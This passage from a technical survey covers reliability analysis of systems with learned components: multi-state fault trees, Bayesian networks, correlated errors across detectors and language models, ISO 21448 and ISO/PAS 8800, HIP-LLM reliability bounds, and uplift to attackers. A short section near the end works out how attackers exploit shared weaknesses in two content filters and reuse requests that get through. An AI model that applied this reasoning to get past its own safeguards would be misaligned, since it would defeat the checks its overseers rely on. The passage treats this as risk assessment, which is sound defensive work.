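Many systems also consist of subsystems inside larger subsystems, and this structure can keep the tables small. A single table for 27 three-state components would have 7.6 trillion rows. If the components form groups of three, and those groups form larger groups of three, 13 tables with 27 rows each are enough, as long as each group can be described with three states.

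*A recursive algorithm for reliability evaluation of multi-state hierarchical systems* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, February 2026) builds on this structure. The algorithm gives each level of the system its own local Bayesian network. It computes the state probabilities at the bottom level, then uses the results to compute those one level up, and repeats this until it reaches the whole system. Components can be statistically dependent, and they don't have to be in a particular arrangement, such as series or parallel.

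The algorithm computes conditional probabilities as well as overall ones. Suppose the robot's brakes use the same power supply and are weak 2% of the time at normal voltage but 50% of the time at low voltage. The overall probabilities are 0.1076 for a late warning and 0.068 for weak brakes. Multiplying them gives 0.0073 for both together, but the correct probability is 0.0212, almost three times as high, because both are more likely when the voltage is low. A calculation that passed only the overall probabilities up to the next level would miss this dependence.

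Jiang and colleagues report that the algorithm runs 20 to 200 times faster than older methods, and they demonstrate it on a computing cluster that hosts language models and on a self-driving system. The factor of 20 comes from comparisons with generating functions and decision diagrams, where the algorithm cut computing time by up to 95%. The factor of 200 is the best result against Monte Carlo simulation, which draws component states at random many times and counts the outcomes. Simulation takes longer when the answer has to be more precise, so the size of that advantage depends on the precision required. The gains were largest when subsystems depended on one another.

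### Filling in the numbers

Faster algorithms reduce computing time, but someone still has to specify what each combination of input states does at every gate. A gate with three inputs has 8 combinations if each input has two states, and 64 if each has four. If the combinations do not fully determine the output, someone must also assign probabilities to the output states. An output with four states requires three numbers per combination (the fourth follows because they add up to 1), or 192 in all, compared with 8 when the inputs and output each have two states.

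A general rule such as "the output is as bad as the worst input" fills in all 64 rows at once. Byun and Song's composite states shorten a table if the analyst knows that some states make no difference. Both shortcuts depend on how well the analyst knows the system. The robot, for instance, follows neither the worst-input rule nor the best-input rule.

Dependence between components increases the amount of data needed. Two independent three-state detectors need four probabilities, two for each. With the shared power supply, they need nine, and someone has to measure the detectors separately at low voltage, which occurs only a tenth of the time. If nobody can identify the shared causes, ten dependent three-state components need 59,048 probabilities, one for every combination of states except one.

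Liu, Xiahou and colleagues say that reliable and representative data are hard to obtain for multi-state systems. Extra states make this worse by dividing the same test results into smaller groups. Suppose the 0.02 probability that detector A has failed comes from one failure in 50 tests. The 95% range for the true rate is then 0.0005 to 0.107. Every method in this section would give 0.016 as the probability of a missed hazard, but it could be anywhere from 0.010 to 0.042, even if the detectors are independent and A's probability of being weak is held at 0.10.

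## Defining degraded states for a learned component

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that a detector can be "weak". For a pump, an engineer could define "weak" by a worn seal or a drop in flow. A learned component does not wear out, because its behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers set by training), and a stored copy of these does not change with use. If the robot's detector is an image classifier, it can miss one pedestrian and recognise the next with the same weights.

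"Degradation" has an established meaning for the hardware that runs a neural network. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, use "graceful degradation" for a gradual loss of accuracy as hardware faults get worse. They simulate a broken connection by setting its weight to zero. They say that graceful degradation is commonly confused with coping with noisy inputs, which is a different property. A multi-state model suits hardware damage because the number of broken connections can define the states. But classifiers and language models also make mistakes with every weight intact, and for those mistakes the analyst needs another way to define degraded states.

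### What a usable state needs

The methods for combining states only work if each state passes five tests:

1. It excludes the other states. If a detector can be weak and failed at once, the calculation counts some cases twice.
2. Together, the states cover every case. Otherwise their probabilities add up to less than 1 and the missing cases drop out of the result.
3. Somebody can observe it. To estimate a probability, it is enough to find out afterwards, in a test with known answers. To switch to a backup, the system has to find out at the time.
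4. Its consequences are similar throughout. A state that mixes harmless errors with deadly ones has no single correct entry in the structure function's table.
5. Somebody can estimate its probability.

There are four obvious ways to define a degraded state, and none of them passes every test without help:

| Definition | Excludes the others | Covers every case | Observable | Similar consequences | Probability |
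|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average accuracy over a month** | yes | yes | only afterwards | no | twelve observations a year |
| **Grade for each output** | yes | yes | if someone grades it | depends on the grading rule | hard for rare grades |
| **Operating condition** | only if combinations are listed | no | usually | no | from records of use |
| **Warning signal** | yes | yes | at once | no | easy to count |

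### Average accuracy over a period

An operator might call a classifier "good" in any month when its accuracy is at least 95%, "degraded" from 80% up to 95%, and "failed" below 80%. Changes in the inputs can move accuracy between these bands even when the weights stay the same.

Average accuracy does not determine the consequences. Suppose an emergency service uses a speech recogniser for 1,000 calls a month, 200 of them from people with one regional accent. Accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 100. If the errors are spread evenly, every caller faces a 10% risk. If they all occur in calls from people with the accent, the system gets half of those calls wrong, up from a quarter, and makes no mistakes for anyone else. The month counts as "degraded" in both cases. The analyst could define separate states for each group's accuracy, but only for groups that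 somebody thought to measure.

The edges of the bands are also a problem. A system that is 81% accurate is "degraded" and one that is 79% accurate has "failed", although the second makes only two more errors per hundred cases. Systems at 81% and 94% share a state. Tests also can't reliably show which side of a threshold a nearby system is on. With 500 test cases, a system whose true accuracy is 81% will score below 80% about a quarter of the time. Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point takes about 6,000 cases. A threshold is easier to defend if something changes there. For example, if staff can correct only 200 of the recogniser's mistakes a month, an accuracy of 80% marks the point where errors start to go uncorrected.

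An ordinary fault tree can use average accuracy directly, since 90% accuracy means that a randomly chosen output is wrong with probability 0.1. Bands add information only when some months are truly worse than others. If the error rate is 10% in a fifth of the months and 5% in the rest, the overall rate is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. That rate is enough unless several components have their bad months together. In that case, it is better to model a bad month as a shared cause, like the robot's power supply, than as a state of one component.

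### A grade for each output

Harm usually comes from particular outputs rather than from a month's average, so it makes sense to grade individual outputs. The grading rule is then the important choice.

Suppose reviewers check ten points in each answer about a child's fever. One answer gets nine points right but recommends ten times the safe dose. Another has the right dose but leaves out three pieces of useful background. The checklist scores them 0.9 and 0.7, so grading by score ranks the dangerous answer above the harmless one. The first answer is also fluent, which makes things worse because it gives the parent no reason to doubt the dose.

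The reviewers can avoid this by grading each answer on its most serious flaw, with states such as "safe and complete", "safe but incomplete" and "dangerous". This applies the minimum rule for series systems to the parts of an answer. "Dangerous" still covers a range, from a dose that makes a child sick to one that kills, so the analyst may need to split it.

Graders can disagree, as the HealthBench physicians did. Measuring how often a rare grade occurs also takes many graded answers. If 1,000 test answers include no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 dangerous answers per million.

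### An operating condition

An analyst might instead call a component degraded whenever it operates in fog or in an unfamiliar language. This is practical because a system can often recognise fog even when it cannot verify its detector's output.

But fog is a condition of the detector's surroundings. If the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in fog and 1% in clear weather, the "degraded" state consists mostly of correct detections, and the "good" state still contains misses. Fog belongs in the model as a cause, like the low voltage in the power supply example, with its own row of probabilities for the detector's states. The frequency of fog depends on where people use the system.

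Conditions overlap, since fog can occur at night and in heavy traffic. Three yes-or-no conditions therefore require eight mutually exclusive states, one for each combination. Fog also varies continuously in density. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) proposes fuzzy logic for interrelated conditions like these.

No list of conditions is sure to be complete, either. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for complete ignorance of a condition, and argues that automated vehicles in an open environment can never rule it out. The thesis studies when a perception system based on lidar (laser distance measurement) fails to detect other vehicles. Its first model included hidden vehicles, reflections and weather. Adee added traffic density after a statistical search of the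 data suggested it. Such a search can find missing conditions only if they occur in the data.

### A warning signal

Many classifiers report a confidence with each output, and an analyst could treat low confidence as the degraded state. Low-confidence outputs can be identified immediately and are easy to count. But a classifier can also be wrong with high confidence, for example when it mistakes an overturned white lorry for open sky because its training data included no lorries in that position.

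Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. It flags 100 images as uncertain, including 30 of the errors. If the good state is defined as every output the classifier doesn't flag, it includes the other 20 errors. These are the worst errors, because no flag prompts a person or a backup system to step in.

The signal becomes much more useful when the analyst combines it with whether the output was right. Suppose a person takes over every flagged image. There are now three states:

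| State | Images | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and used | 880 | 0.88 |
| Handed over to a person | 100 | 0.10 |
| Wrong and used | 20 | 0.02 |

These happen to equal the probabilities of detector A's good, weak and failed states. The three states exclude each other, cover every image and can be counted in a test with known answers. The consequences within each state are fairly uniform, provided the 20 errors are about equally dangerous. "Handed over" is a real partial service, since the classifier was right about 70 of those images but left the work to a person. It also depends on that person being available, so the tree needs a separate component for them. During operation, though, the system still can't distinguish the first state from the third.

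An independent monitor can catch some confident errors. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one called FAME, which checks a running AI component against formal specifications and triggers a safe state when it detects a failure. The monitor does not rely on the component's own confidence, but a specification covers only the errors that its writers could describe.

### Hazards without a fault

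Car engineers also have to deal with components that cause accidents without breaking. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". These include specifications that require the wrong thing and components that perform too poorly. BSI, the British standards body, describes the standard's subject as hazardous behaviour in the absence of faults.

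Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe the standard's causal chain. A triggering condition, such as bad weather combined with an unusual-looking vehicle, activates an insufficiency, such as a low detection rate. The detector misses the vehicle, the car fails to brake, and a collision may follow if nobody intervenes. The operating condition and the bad output are therefore separate steps in the chain.

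The standard grades the hazard by its severity, by how often the dangerous situation arises and by how well people can control it, but it does not grade the insufficiency itself. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains how a component supplier can derive an allowed rate for each insufficiency from assumptions about the whole vehicle. That rate limits how often the insufficiency occurs but does not distinguish mild cases from bad ones.

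### Deficiencies in the fault tree

*Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (Zeller, 2022) extends component fault trees to cover these insufficiencies. Component fault trees give each component its own small tree, which failures enter and leave through the component's connections. Engineers can build these trees separately and then join them. Zeller added a new kind of basic event, the deficiency, which combines a weakness of the component with the condition that triggers it.

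In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller applied the method to a small rover that brakes automatically. Ultrasonic sensors measure distance, a neural network looks for pedestrians in the camera image, and another component combines their outputs. The analysis covers two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. A cut set can include, for example, both a broken ultrasonic sensor and a network that overlooks pedestrians in poor light. An ordinary tree that listed only broken parts would leave out the network's error.

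The method treats a deficiency as either present or absent, so it identifies a failure but not its degree. It doesn't quantify deficiencies either. Zeller reported in 2023 that no approach for doing so was available yet and suggested Bayesian networks as a possibility. He used the cut sets only to show where protection was missing. Adee's thesis, from the same year, used a Bayesian network to estimate how often lidar perception missed vehicles under particular conditions, which is the kind of number needed to quantify a deficiency.

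Zeller also questioned whether the weakness and its trigger should always be a single event. If they are separate events, the tree can show one trigger, such as fog, as a shared cause of camera and lidar failures.

### Failures in the development process

Another approach is to look for what went wrong before the component was used. *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method manufacturers use to find weak points in a production process. It divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and lists possible failures and remedies for each. For example, slow data collection can leave a model trained on the wrong season, and relying on a single metric can give an incomplete picture of performance, as the speech recogniser's 90% did.

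The team rates each failure for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number. This number grades how urgently a step in the process needs attention, not how badly the finished model performs. Multiplying the ratings also treats rankings as amounts, as adding the robot's detector scores did. On the usual scales of 1 to 10, a failure that could kill someone, rated 10 for severity and 2 for each of the others, scores 40, the same as a nuisance rated 2, 5 and 4.

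"Trained on last winter's images" can still appear in a fault tree as a cause of poor detection, but the tree would need a probability for it and the resulting change in detection. The risk priority number provides neither. Schmitt and colleagues say a worked demonstration of the method's benefits is still to come.

### Grading a run of missed detections

Czarnecki and Kuwajima grade the failure itself, defining it by how much time the car loses. They point out that a detector can usually miss an obstacle in one camera frame without danger, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but a long run of misses can be dangerous.

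In their example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It plans to brake gently for 15 seconds and stop 5 metres short. Whenever the system loses sight of the vehicle, the car stops braking and may even accelerate. When it sees the vehicle again, it brakes as hard as it needs to, up to a limit of 8 metres per second squared. The equations of motion then give the worst crash that each total length of interruption could cause:

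| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | no collision | none |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 (mildest) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 (most severe) |

At ten frames per second, the approach takes at most 150 frames, and fewer than 19 misses cannot cause a collision. With 19 or more, the brakes may not be enough to prevent one, which gives this threshold a justification that the line between 79% and 81% lacked.

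The states exclude each other and cover every possible interruption. Engineers can observe them in recorded test drives where they know what was on the road. The consequences within a state are similar only in that they share a worst case. In one of the paper's examples, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, which belongs to class S1. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds would cause the same impact. The table still puts the two interruptions with the most severe cases because they total 4 seconds. The method accepts this kind of error because it can only overstate the severity.

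The example also shows that average accuracy is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a detector has an average accuracy of 95%. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses a given vehicle in 19 or more of 150 frames is about 1 in 5,000. If it instead misses one vehicle in twenty in every frame and never misses the others, the chance is 1 in 20.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima put these results into an adapted fault tree whose events are patterns, such as "enough misses for a crash of class S2 or worse". Each pattern either occurs or does not, so the tree remains two-valued and represents the grades with several nested events. They propose testing the detector under different conditions to estimate each pattern's probability. The table applies only to this scenario. A faster car or a wet road requires new thresholds, and the basic calculation assumes that the car measures its speed and distance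 perfectly.

### What the newer standard adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with learned components. It puts poor outputs, which it calls "output insufficiencies", in a separate category from systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also has sections on classifying errors by their effect on safety, limiting how often output insufficiencies occur, and choosing metrics and thresholds.

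The reason for a particular threshold must still come from elsewhere. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and target metrics for the AI component. The paper argues that they have not done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Operating experience can partly fill this gap, since *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that the standard also recommends deriving safety requirements from insufficiencies found in operation.

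Degraded states are easier to define for some components than for others. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the standard to a learned component that estimates how much charge a car's battery has left. The estimate's error is measured in percentage points, and an engineer can work out how large an overestimate would leave the driver stranded.

Language models have no such scale. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines their use in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them. One problem it discusses is delay, which engineers can measure in seconds and grade much as Czarnecki and Kuwajima graded lost braking time. Another is value alignment, meaning whether the system acts as people want it to, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections. No equation of motion connects the wording of an answer to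 the harm it causes, so people have to judge where to set the boundary between "degraded" and "failed".

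## When the failure depends on the situation

Once an analyst has defined what "failed" means for a learned component, a fault tree still needs a probability that it fails. That probability depends on the input as well as the component, but the tree assigns it to the component alone, as if a detector had a 1% chance of failing in every situation. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so chance enters only through which image arrives next. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can answer the same question well one time and badly the next, but the chance of a bad answer still depends on the question.

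### One number for each operational profile

Ordinary programs also fail on particular inputs. Software engineers therefore specify an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. A component has a definite failure probability only when the profile is specified.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this idea to classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and write the probability of misclassification as a weighted sum:

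λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an input from that cell. In a test on artificial data with 62,500 cells, the error rate was 0.30% when all cells were weighted equally and 0.49% when they were weighted by the estimated profile. Errors were concentrated near the border between two classes, where inputs were also common.

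Dong and colleagues then use misclassification as a basic event in a fault tree for an underwater inspection robot. The top event is the robot coming too close to the equipment. They estimate the profile from the available data, but concede that developers often collect similar amounts for every category, regardless of how often each occurs in use. Where a cell has no labelled data, they treat the classifier's majority answer as correct, so a cell in which the classifier is always wrong would count as free of errors.

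### Two detectors in fog

An average over the profile is enough for a single component but not for two that face the same situation, as with the shared power supply. Suppose a robot has two detectors of the same type. Each misses 0.1% of hazards in clear weather and 10% in fog, and fog makes up one eleventh of use.

one detector misses: 10/11 × 0.001 + 1/11 × 0.10 = 0.01

both miss, if independent: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

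both miss, if independent within each kind of weather: 10/11 × 0.001² + 1/11 × 0.10² = 0.00091

An AND gate that uses the correct average miss rate of 1% gives 1 joint miss in 10,000 uses, but the true figure is about 9, and 99.9% of those happen in fog.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the general rule that the probability of two components both failing is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance, which measures how far the two failure rates rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.00081, about eight times the product. Because of the same dependence, the independent formula slightly overestimates the failure probability at an OR gate. It gives 0.0199 for the probability that at least one detector misses, and the actual value is 0.0191.

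Even 9 in 10,000 may be too low. If half the fog is thin, with a 2% miss rate, and half is dense, with an 18% miss rate, each detector still misses 10% of hazards in fog, but the probability that both miss rises to 15 in 10,000. For two identical detectors, dividing the situations more finely can raise the figure but never lower it.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the second detector is a different type that misses 0.1% of hazards in fog and 1.09% in clear weather. Its average is again 1%, but both detectors miss the same hazard about 0.2 times in 10,000, a fifth of the rate if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different designs can achieve this.

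### Why extra states do not help

A multi-state tree with a state for degraded detectors still gives the wrong answer if it treats the detectors as independent. Suppose the analyst adds a "weak" state, in which a detector notices the hazard late. Each detector is weak 1% of the time in clear weather and 34% in fog, or 4% on average. As with the earlier robot, the hazard goes unnoticed if both detectors have failed, or if one has failed and the other is weak. Treating the detectors as independent gives a probability of 0.0009, but the correct figure is 0.0071, about eight times as high.

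Giving each detector its own "in fog" state doesn't improve the estimate. If the tree treats these states as independent, it puts one detector in fog and the other in clear weather 17% of the time, even though both are on the same robot. The calculated probability that both miss stays at 1 in 10,000. The tree has to include fog once, as a condition both detectors share.

### Shared mistakes in practice

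The fog example is invented, but Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 that independently written programs do not fail independently. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, attributed this to some inputs being hard for every version.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Because these were conventional programs, the result applies to the code that learned components write rather than to the components' own failures.

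*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It finds that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models outvoting strong ones could explain part of the shortfall, so the 87% agreement is clearer evidence of shared errors. A fault tree that put these models under an AND gate and multiplied their error rates would greatly overstate the benefit of consulting a second model.

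### Putting the situation in the tree

The simplest fix is to draw one tree for each situation. The robot's two detectors miss together 1 time in 100 in fog and 1 time in a million in clear weather. Weighting the two results by the profile gives the correct 0.00091. The separate results are also more useful than the average, because an operator who sees them might keep the robot indoors on foggy days. But covering ten yes-or-no conditions this way would require 1,024 trees.

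A single tree can instead include fog as a basic event that feeds into both detectors:

A misses = A misses in any weather OR (fog AND A blinded by fog)

B has the same rule, and an AND gate joins the two. "Misses in any weather" has probability 0.001 and "blinded by fog" 0.0991, which together give each detector a 10% miss rate in fog. The minimal cut set {fog, A blinded, B blinded} has probability 1/11 × 0.0991² = 0.00089 and accounts for 98% of the risk. The tree is still ordinary, but fog appears in it twice, so the analyst must calculate with cut sets or a decision diagram instead of multiplying gate by gate.

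Both repairs become awkward when situations have several levels or influence one another. A Bayesian network handles these cases with conditional tables, as it did for the shared power supply. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, compare such a network with a fault tree for a car that has two sensors and a component that fuses their results. In the fault tree, sensor 1 has trouble when an object is small (probability 0.2) or largely hidden (0.1), and then misses it 5% of the time. Sensor 2 has trouble when traffic is dense (0.4) and the object is far away (0.3), and then misses it 7% of the time:

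sensor 1 misses: (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.05 = 0.014

sensor 2 misses: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.0084

both miss: 0.014 × 0.0084 = 0.00012

This treats the four conditions as independent, but dense traffic also hides objects. The network therefore has arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion, which now has three levels (not hidden, partly hidden and largely hidden). In dense traffic, 27% of small objects are largely hidden, compared with 5% in light traffic. Each sensor has its own table of how often it misses objects. Sensor 2, for example, misses 6.4% of distant objects in dense traffic and 0.24% in light traffic. The extra levels describe the situation, while the sensors' outputs still have only two states, "missed" and "detected".

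Multiplying out these tables gives a probability of 0.00019 that the car misses an object, about 60% more than the fault tree gives. Most of the increase comes from sensor 2, which has a higher average miss rate in the new tables, 1.2%. The shared cause makes a joint miss only about 6% more likely than it would be if the sensors were independent, because traffic has little effect on sensor 1 and so few situations are hard for both. The error from assuming independence depends on this overlap, which an analyst can only find by testing both sensors in the same situations.

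The arrows matter when an engineer wants to change something. In another of the paper's examples, a camera misses 5.5% of objects and does better in bright scenes because these are mostly sunny, without rain or snow. Brightening the camera's pictures doesn't remove rain or snow, and it raises the miss rate to 5.66%. Moving the pictures towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. Gansch and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration and say the method still needs validation on a real system.

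### HIP-LLM: reliability bounds for language models

Language models face a much wider range of inputs than a car's sensors. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes HIP-LLM, a method for estimating how reliable a model is under a stated profile. The paper defines reliability as the probability that the model completes the next n tasks without a failure.

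HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. The calculation runs from the bottom up:

1. Testers count the correct answers in each subdomain. The model's true success rate there, θ, is unknown.
2. The method assumes that the success rates within a domain vary around a common average, μ, with a second parameter, ν, for how alike they are. Good results in basic Python therefore raise the estimate for data science, especially if data science has few tests. Different domains do not affect each other.
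3. The profile supplies a weight for each subdomain, and the weighted average of the θs is the domain's success rate. A second set of weights combines the domains into an overall rate, p.
4. The probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ.

Like any Bayesian method, this needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the assessor believed before the tests. HIP-LLM accepts a range of priors because an assessor can seldom justify just one. For example, an assessor might expect a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 on reasoning tasks, and be as confident as if that estimate came from 30 to 100 earlier tests. The method repeats the calculation for many priors in the range and reports the lowest and highest results. This is a form of imprecise probability, which uses a set of probabilities when the evidence does not support a single one.

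Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 0.909 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 0.552 on RACE-H, which uses school reading tests. Its success rate would be 87% if RACE-H tasks made up 10% of its reading work and BoolQ tasks the rest, but 59% if RACE-H tasks made up 90%. That shift would lower the chance of ten successes in a row from 26% to 0.5%, with no change in the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.900 on BoolQ and 0.840 on RACE-H, so the same shift would lower its success rate only from 89% to 85%.

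The comparison shows how the profile works but is poor evidence about GPT-4o. Elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o second of the four models on RACE-H, which contradicts the score of 0.552. It also gives each model a chance of about 0.80 to 0.87 of succeeding at its next task, but GPT-4o's benchmark scores and the paper's weights imply 0.68.

A simulation gives a better idea of the bounds because the true success rate is known, in this case 0.586. After 1,900 tests with the correct profile, the median estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582 depending on the prior, all below the true rate. The widest 90% interval, taken over all the priors, ran from 0.545 to 0.610 and contained the true rate.

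These bounds account for the limited number of tests and uncertainty about the prior, but not for uncertainty about the profile, because the calculation treats the profile's weights as fixed. The model could in principle accept uncertain weights. More testing under a wrong profile would therefore produce tighter bounds around a wrong number. In the benchmark experiments, the weights came from the dataset sizes, which made coding 15% of use and reading 85%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call this a stand-in and suggest building real profiles by sorting and counting the tasks in usage logs.

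The formula pⁿ also assumes that each task is drawn independently from the whole profile. Suppose half of GPT-4o's users bring only yes-or-no questions and the other half only school reading tests. At the scores above, the average success rate is 0.73, and the formula gives a 4% chance of ten successes in a row. Because each user brings only one kind of task, the actual chance for a randomly chosen user is 19%, the average of 39% for one group and 0.3% for the other. Starting each task in a new chat, as the method requires, removes the influence of earlier conversations, but each user's tasks are still all of one kind.

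### Drift, updates and attackers

A profile can change after the tests. If fog becomes more common in winter and makes up a third of the robot's use, each detector misses 3.4% of hazards and both miss 0.33%. The analyst can calculate this without new tests because only the weights have changed. Wildfire smoke is harder to handle because nobody has measured the detectors in it. Profiles estimated from usage logs also lag behind current use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changing profiles to future work, but point to existing software methods that update a profile as new records arrive.

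An update to the model changes the failure rates, even if people use it as before. Suppose new weights lower each detector's miss rate in clear weather from 0.1% to 0.01% but raise it in fog from 10% to 10.5%. The average miss rate falls from 1% to 0.96%, but the probability that both detectors miss rises from 9.1 to 10 in 10,000. A developer who checked only the average would approve the update. Retesting in each situation would reveal the problem, but detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% takes thousands of tests in fog. Updates can also shift the profile, since people may bring harder tasks to a model that has improved.

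An attacker who chooses the inputs can override the profile and put all the weight in the sum λ on the cell with the highest failure rate, so the average no longer limits the risk. If the attacker can surround the robot with artificial fog, both detectors miss together 1% of the time, eleven times the average for ordinary use. If the attacker can also find an image that both detectors always misread, the probability of a joint miss is 1 for as long as that image works.

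An attacker needs fewer attempts when safeguards share weaknesses. Suppose a request has to get past two content filters, each of which lets 1% of such requests through. Trying requests at random takes 10,000 attempts on average if the filters fail independently, but about 1,100 if their errors overlap as much as the detectors' misses did. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer, and can reuse or share a request that works.

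Attackers react to the defence, so measuring their current behaviour does not restore a fixed profile. If the developer blocks one successful request, attackers move to another, and the frequencies observed before the fix no longer apply. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues separate security from reliability for the related reason that a security analysis normally needs an explicit threat model, which describes who is attacking and what they can do.

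A fault tree can still use a probability for a basic event that specifies these conditions, such as "a skilled attacker with 1,000 attempts and no access to the weights gets a dangerous answer". Testers can estimate this probability by having skilled people try. The estimate applies only to that skill level, number of attempts and model version, so an attacker with a million attempts needs a separate basic event.

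## Harm and attacker assistance in graded outcomes

An attacker who gets a dangerous answer from a language model may do nothing with it, give up halfway through a project, or cause damage ranging from a nuisance to a catastrophe. A fault tree with the top event "attack succeeds" leaves out unfinished projects and treats all successes alike. A graded top event can describe how much harm occurs, or how far an attacker gets with and without AI.

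### Severity classes

To grade harm, the analyst lists severity classes in order, from none to catastrophic. A higher class is worse, unlike the robot's detector levels, where higher was better. Each class has an exceedance probability, which is the probability that harm reaches that class or a worse one. Each class can have its own ordinary fault tree, as with the robot's warnings.

Suppose attackers can cost an online service nothing, $1 million, $10 million or $1 billion in a year. Two services face these risks:

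| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of $1 million or more** | 0.55 | 0.1405 |
| **Loss of $10 million or more** | 0.05 | 0.0405 |
| **Loss of $1 billion** | 0 | 0.0005 |

To get the expected loss, the analyst multiplies each probability by the amount that its class adds to the class below, then sums the results. In millions of dollars:

A: 1 × 0.55 + 9 × 0.05 + 990 × 0 = 1

B: 1 × 0.1405 + 9 × 0.0405 + 990 × 0.0005 = 1

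Both services have an expected loss of $1 million a year. Service A loses money in more than half of all years, but never more than $10 million. Service B loses money less often, but half of its expected loss comes from a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of a $1 billion disaster. A company that could survive losing $10 million but not $1 billion has good reason to prefer A's risks, and it could not tell this from the expected losses, which are the same.

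Aviation regulators directly limit how often the worst class of failure may occur. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

### Uplift as a difference between two distributions

Uplift is the change that access to an AI system makes to what an attacker achieves. With graded outcomes, it is the difference between two distributions, one with AI and one without, and it can vary from level to level:

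uplift at level j = P(level j or higher, with AI) − P(level j or higher, without AI)

Imagine a harmful project in three stages, with these results:

| Stage completed | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | 0.40 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| **Working part** | 0.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |
| **Whole project** | 0.020 | 0.025 | +0.005 |

A two-state analysis would record only the last row, a rise of half a percentage point. But more than twice as many attackers now get as far as a working part. The share of these attackers who go on to finish falls from 13% to 7%, so many more people than before fail at the last stage. If a later model enabled half of those with a working part to finish, full success would rise to 17.5%.

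Partial progress is also easier to measure. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial would need nearly 14,000 people in each group to detect the rise from 2.0% to 2.5%, but only about 70 in each to detect the rise from 15% to 35%.

Partial progress matters only if it is dangerous in itself or makes later success more likely. If the last stage requires a material that attackers can't get, the extra working parts may never lead to a successful attack. The two distributions also don't show whom the AI helped. A rise in the success rate from 2% to 2.5% could mean that the AI helped 0.5% of attackers and hindered nobody, or that it helped 2.5% and misled the 2% who would have succeeded alone.

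### A laboratory trial with novices

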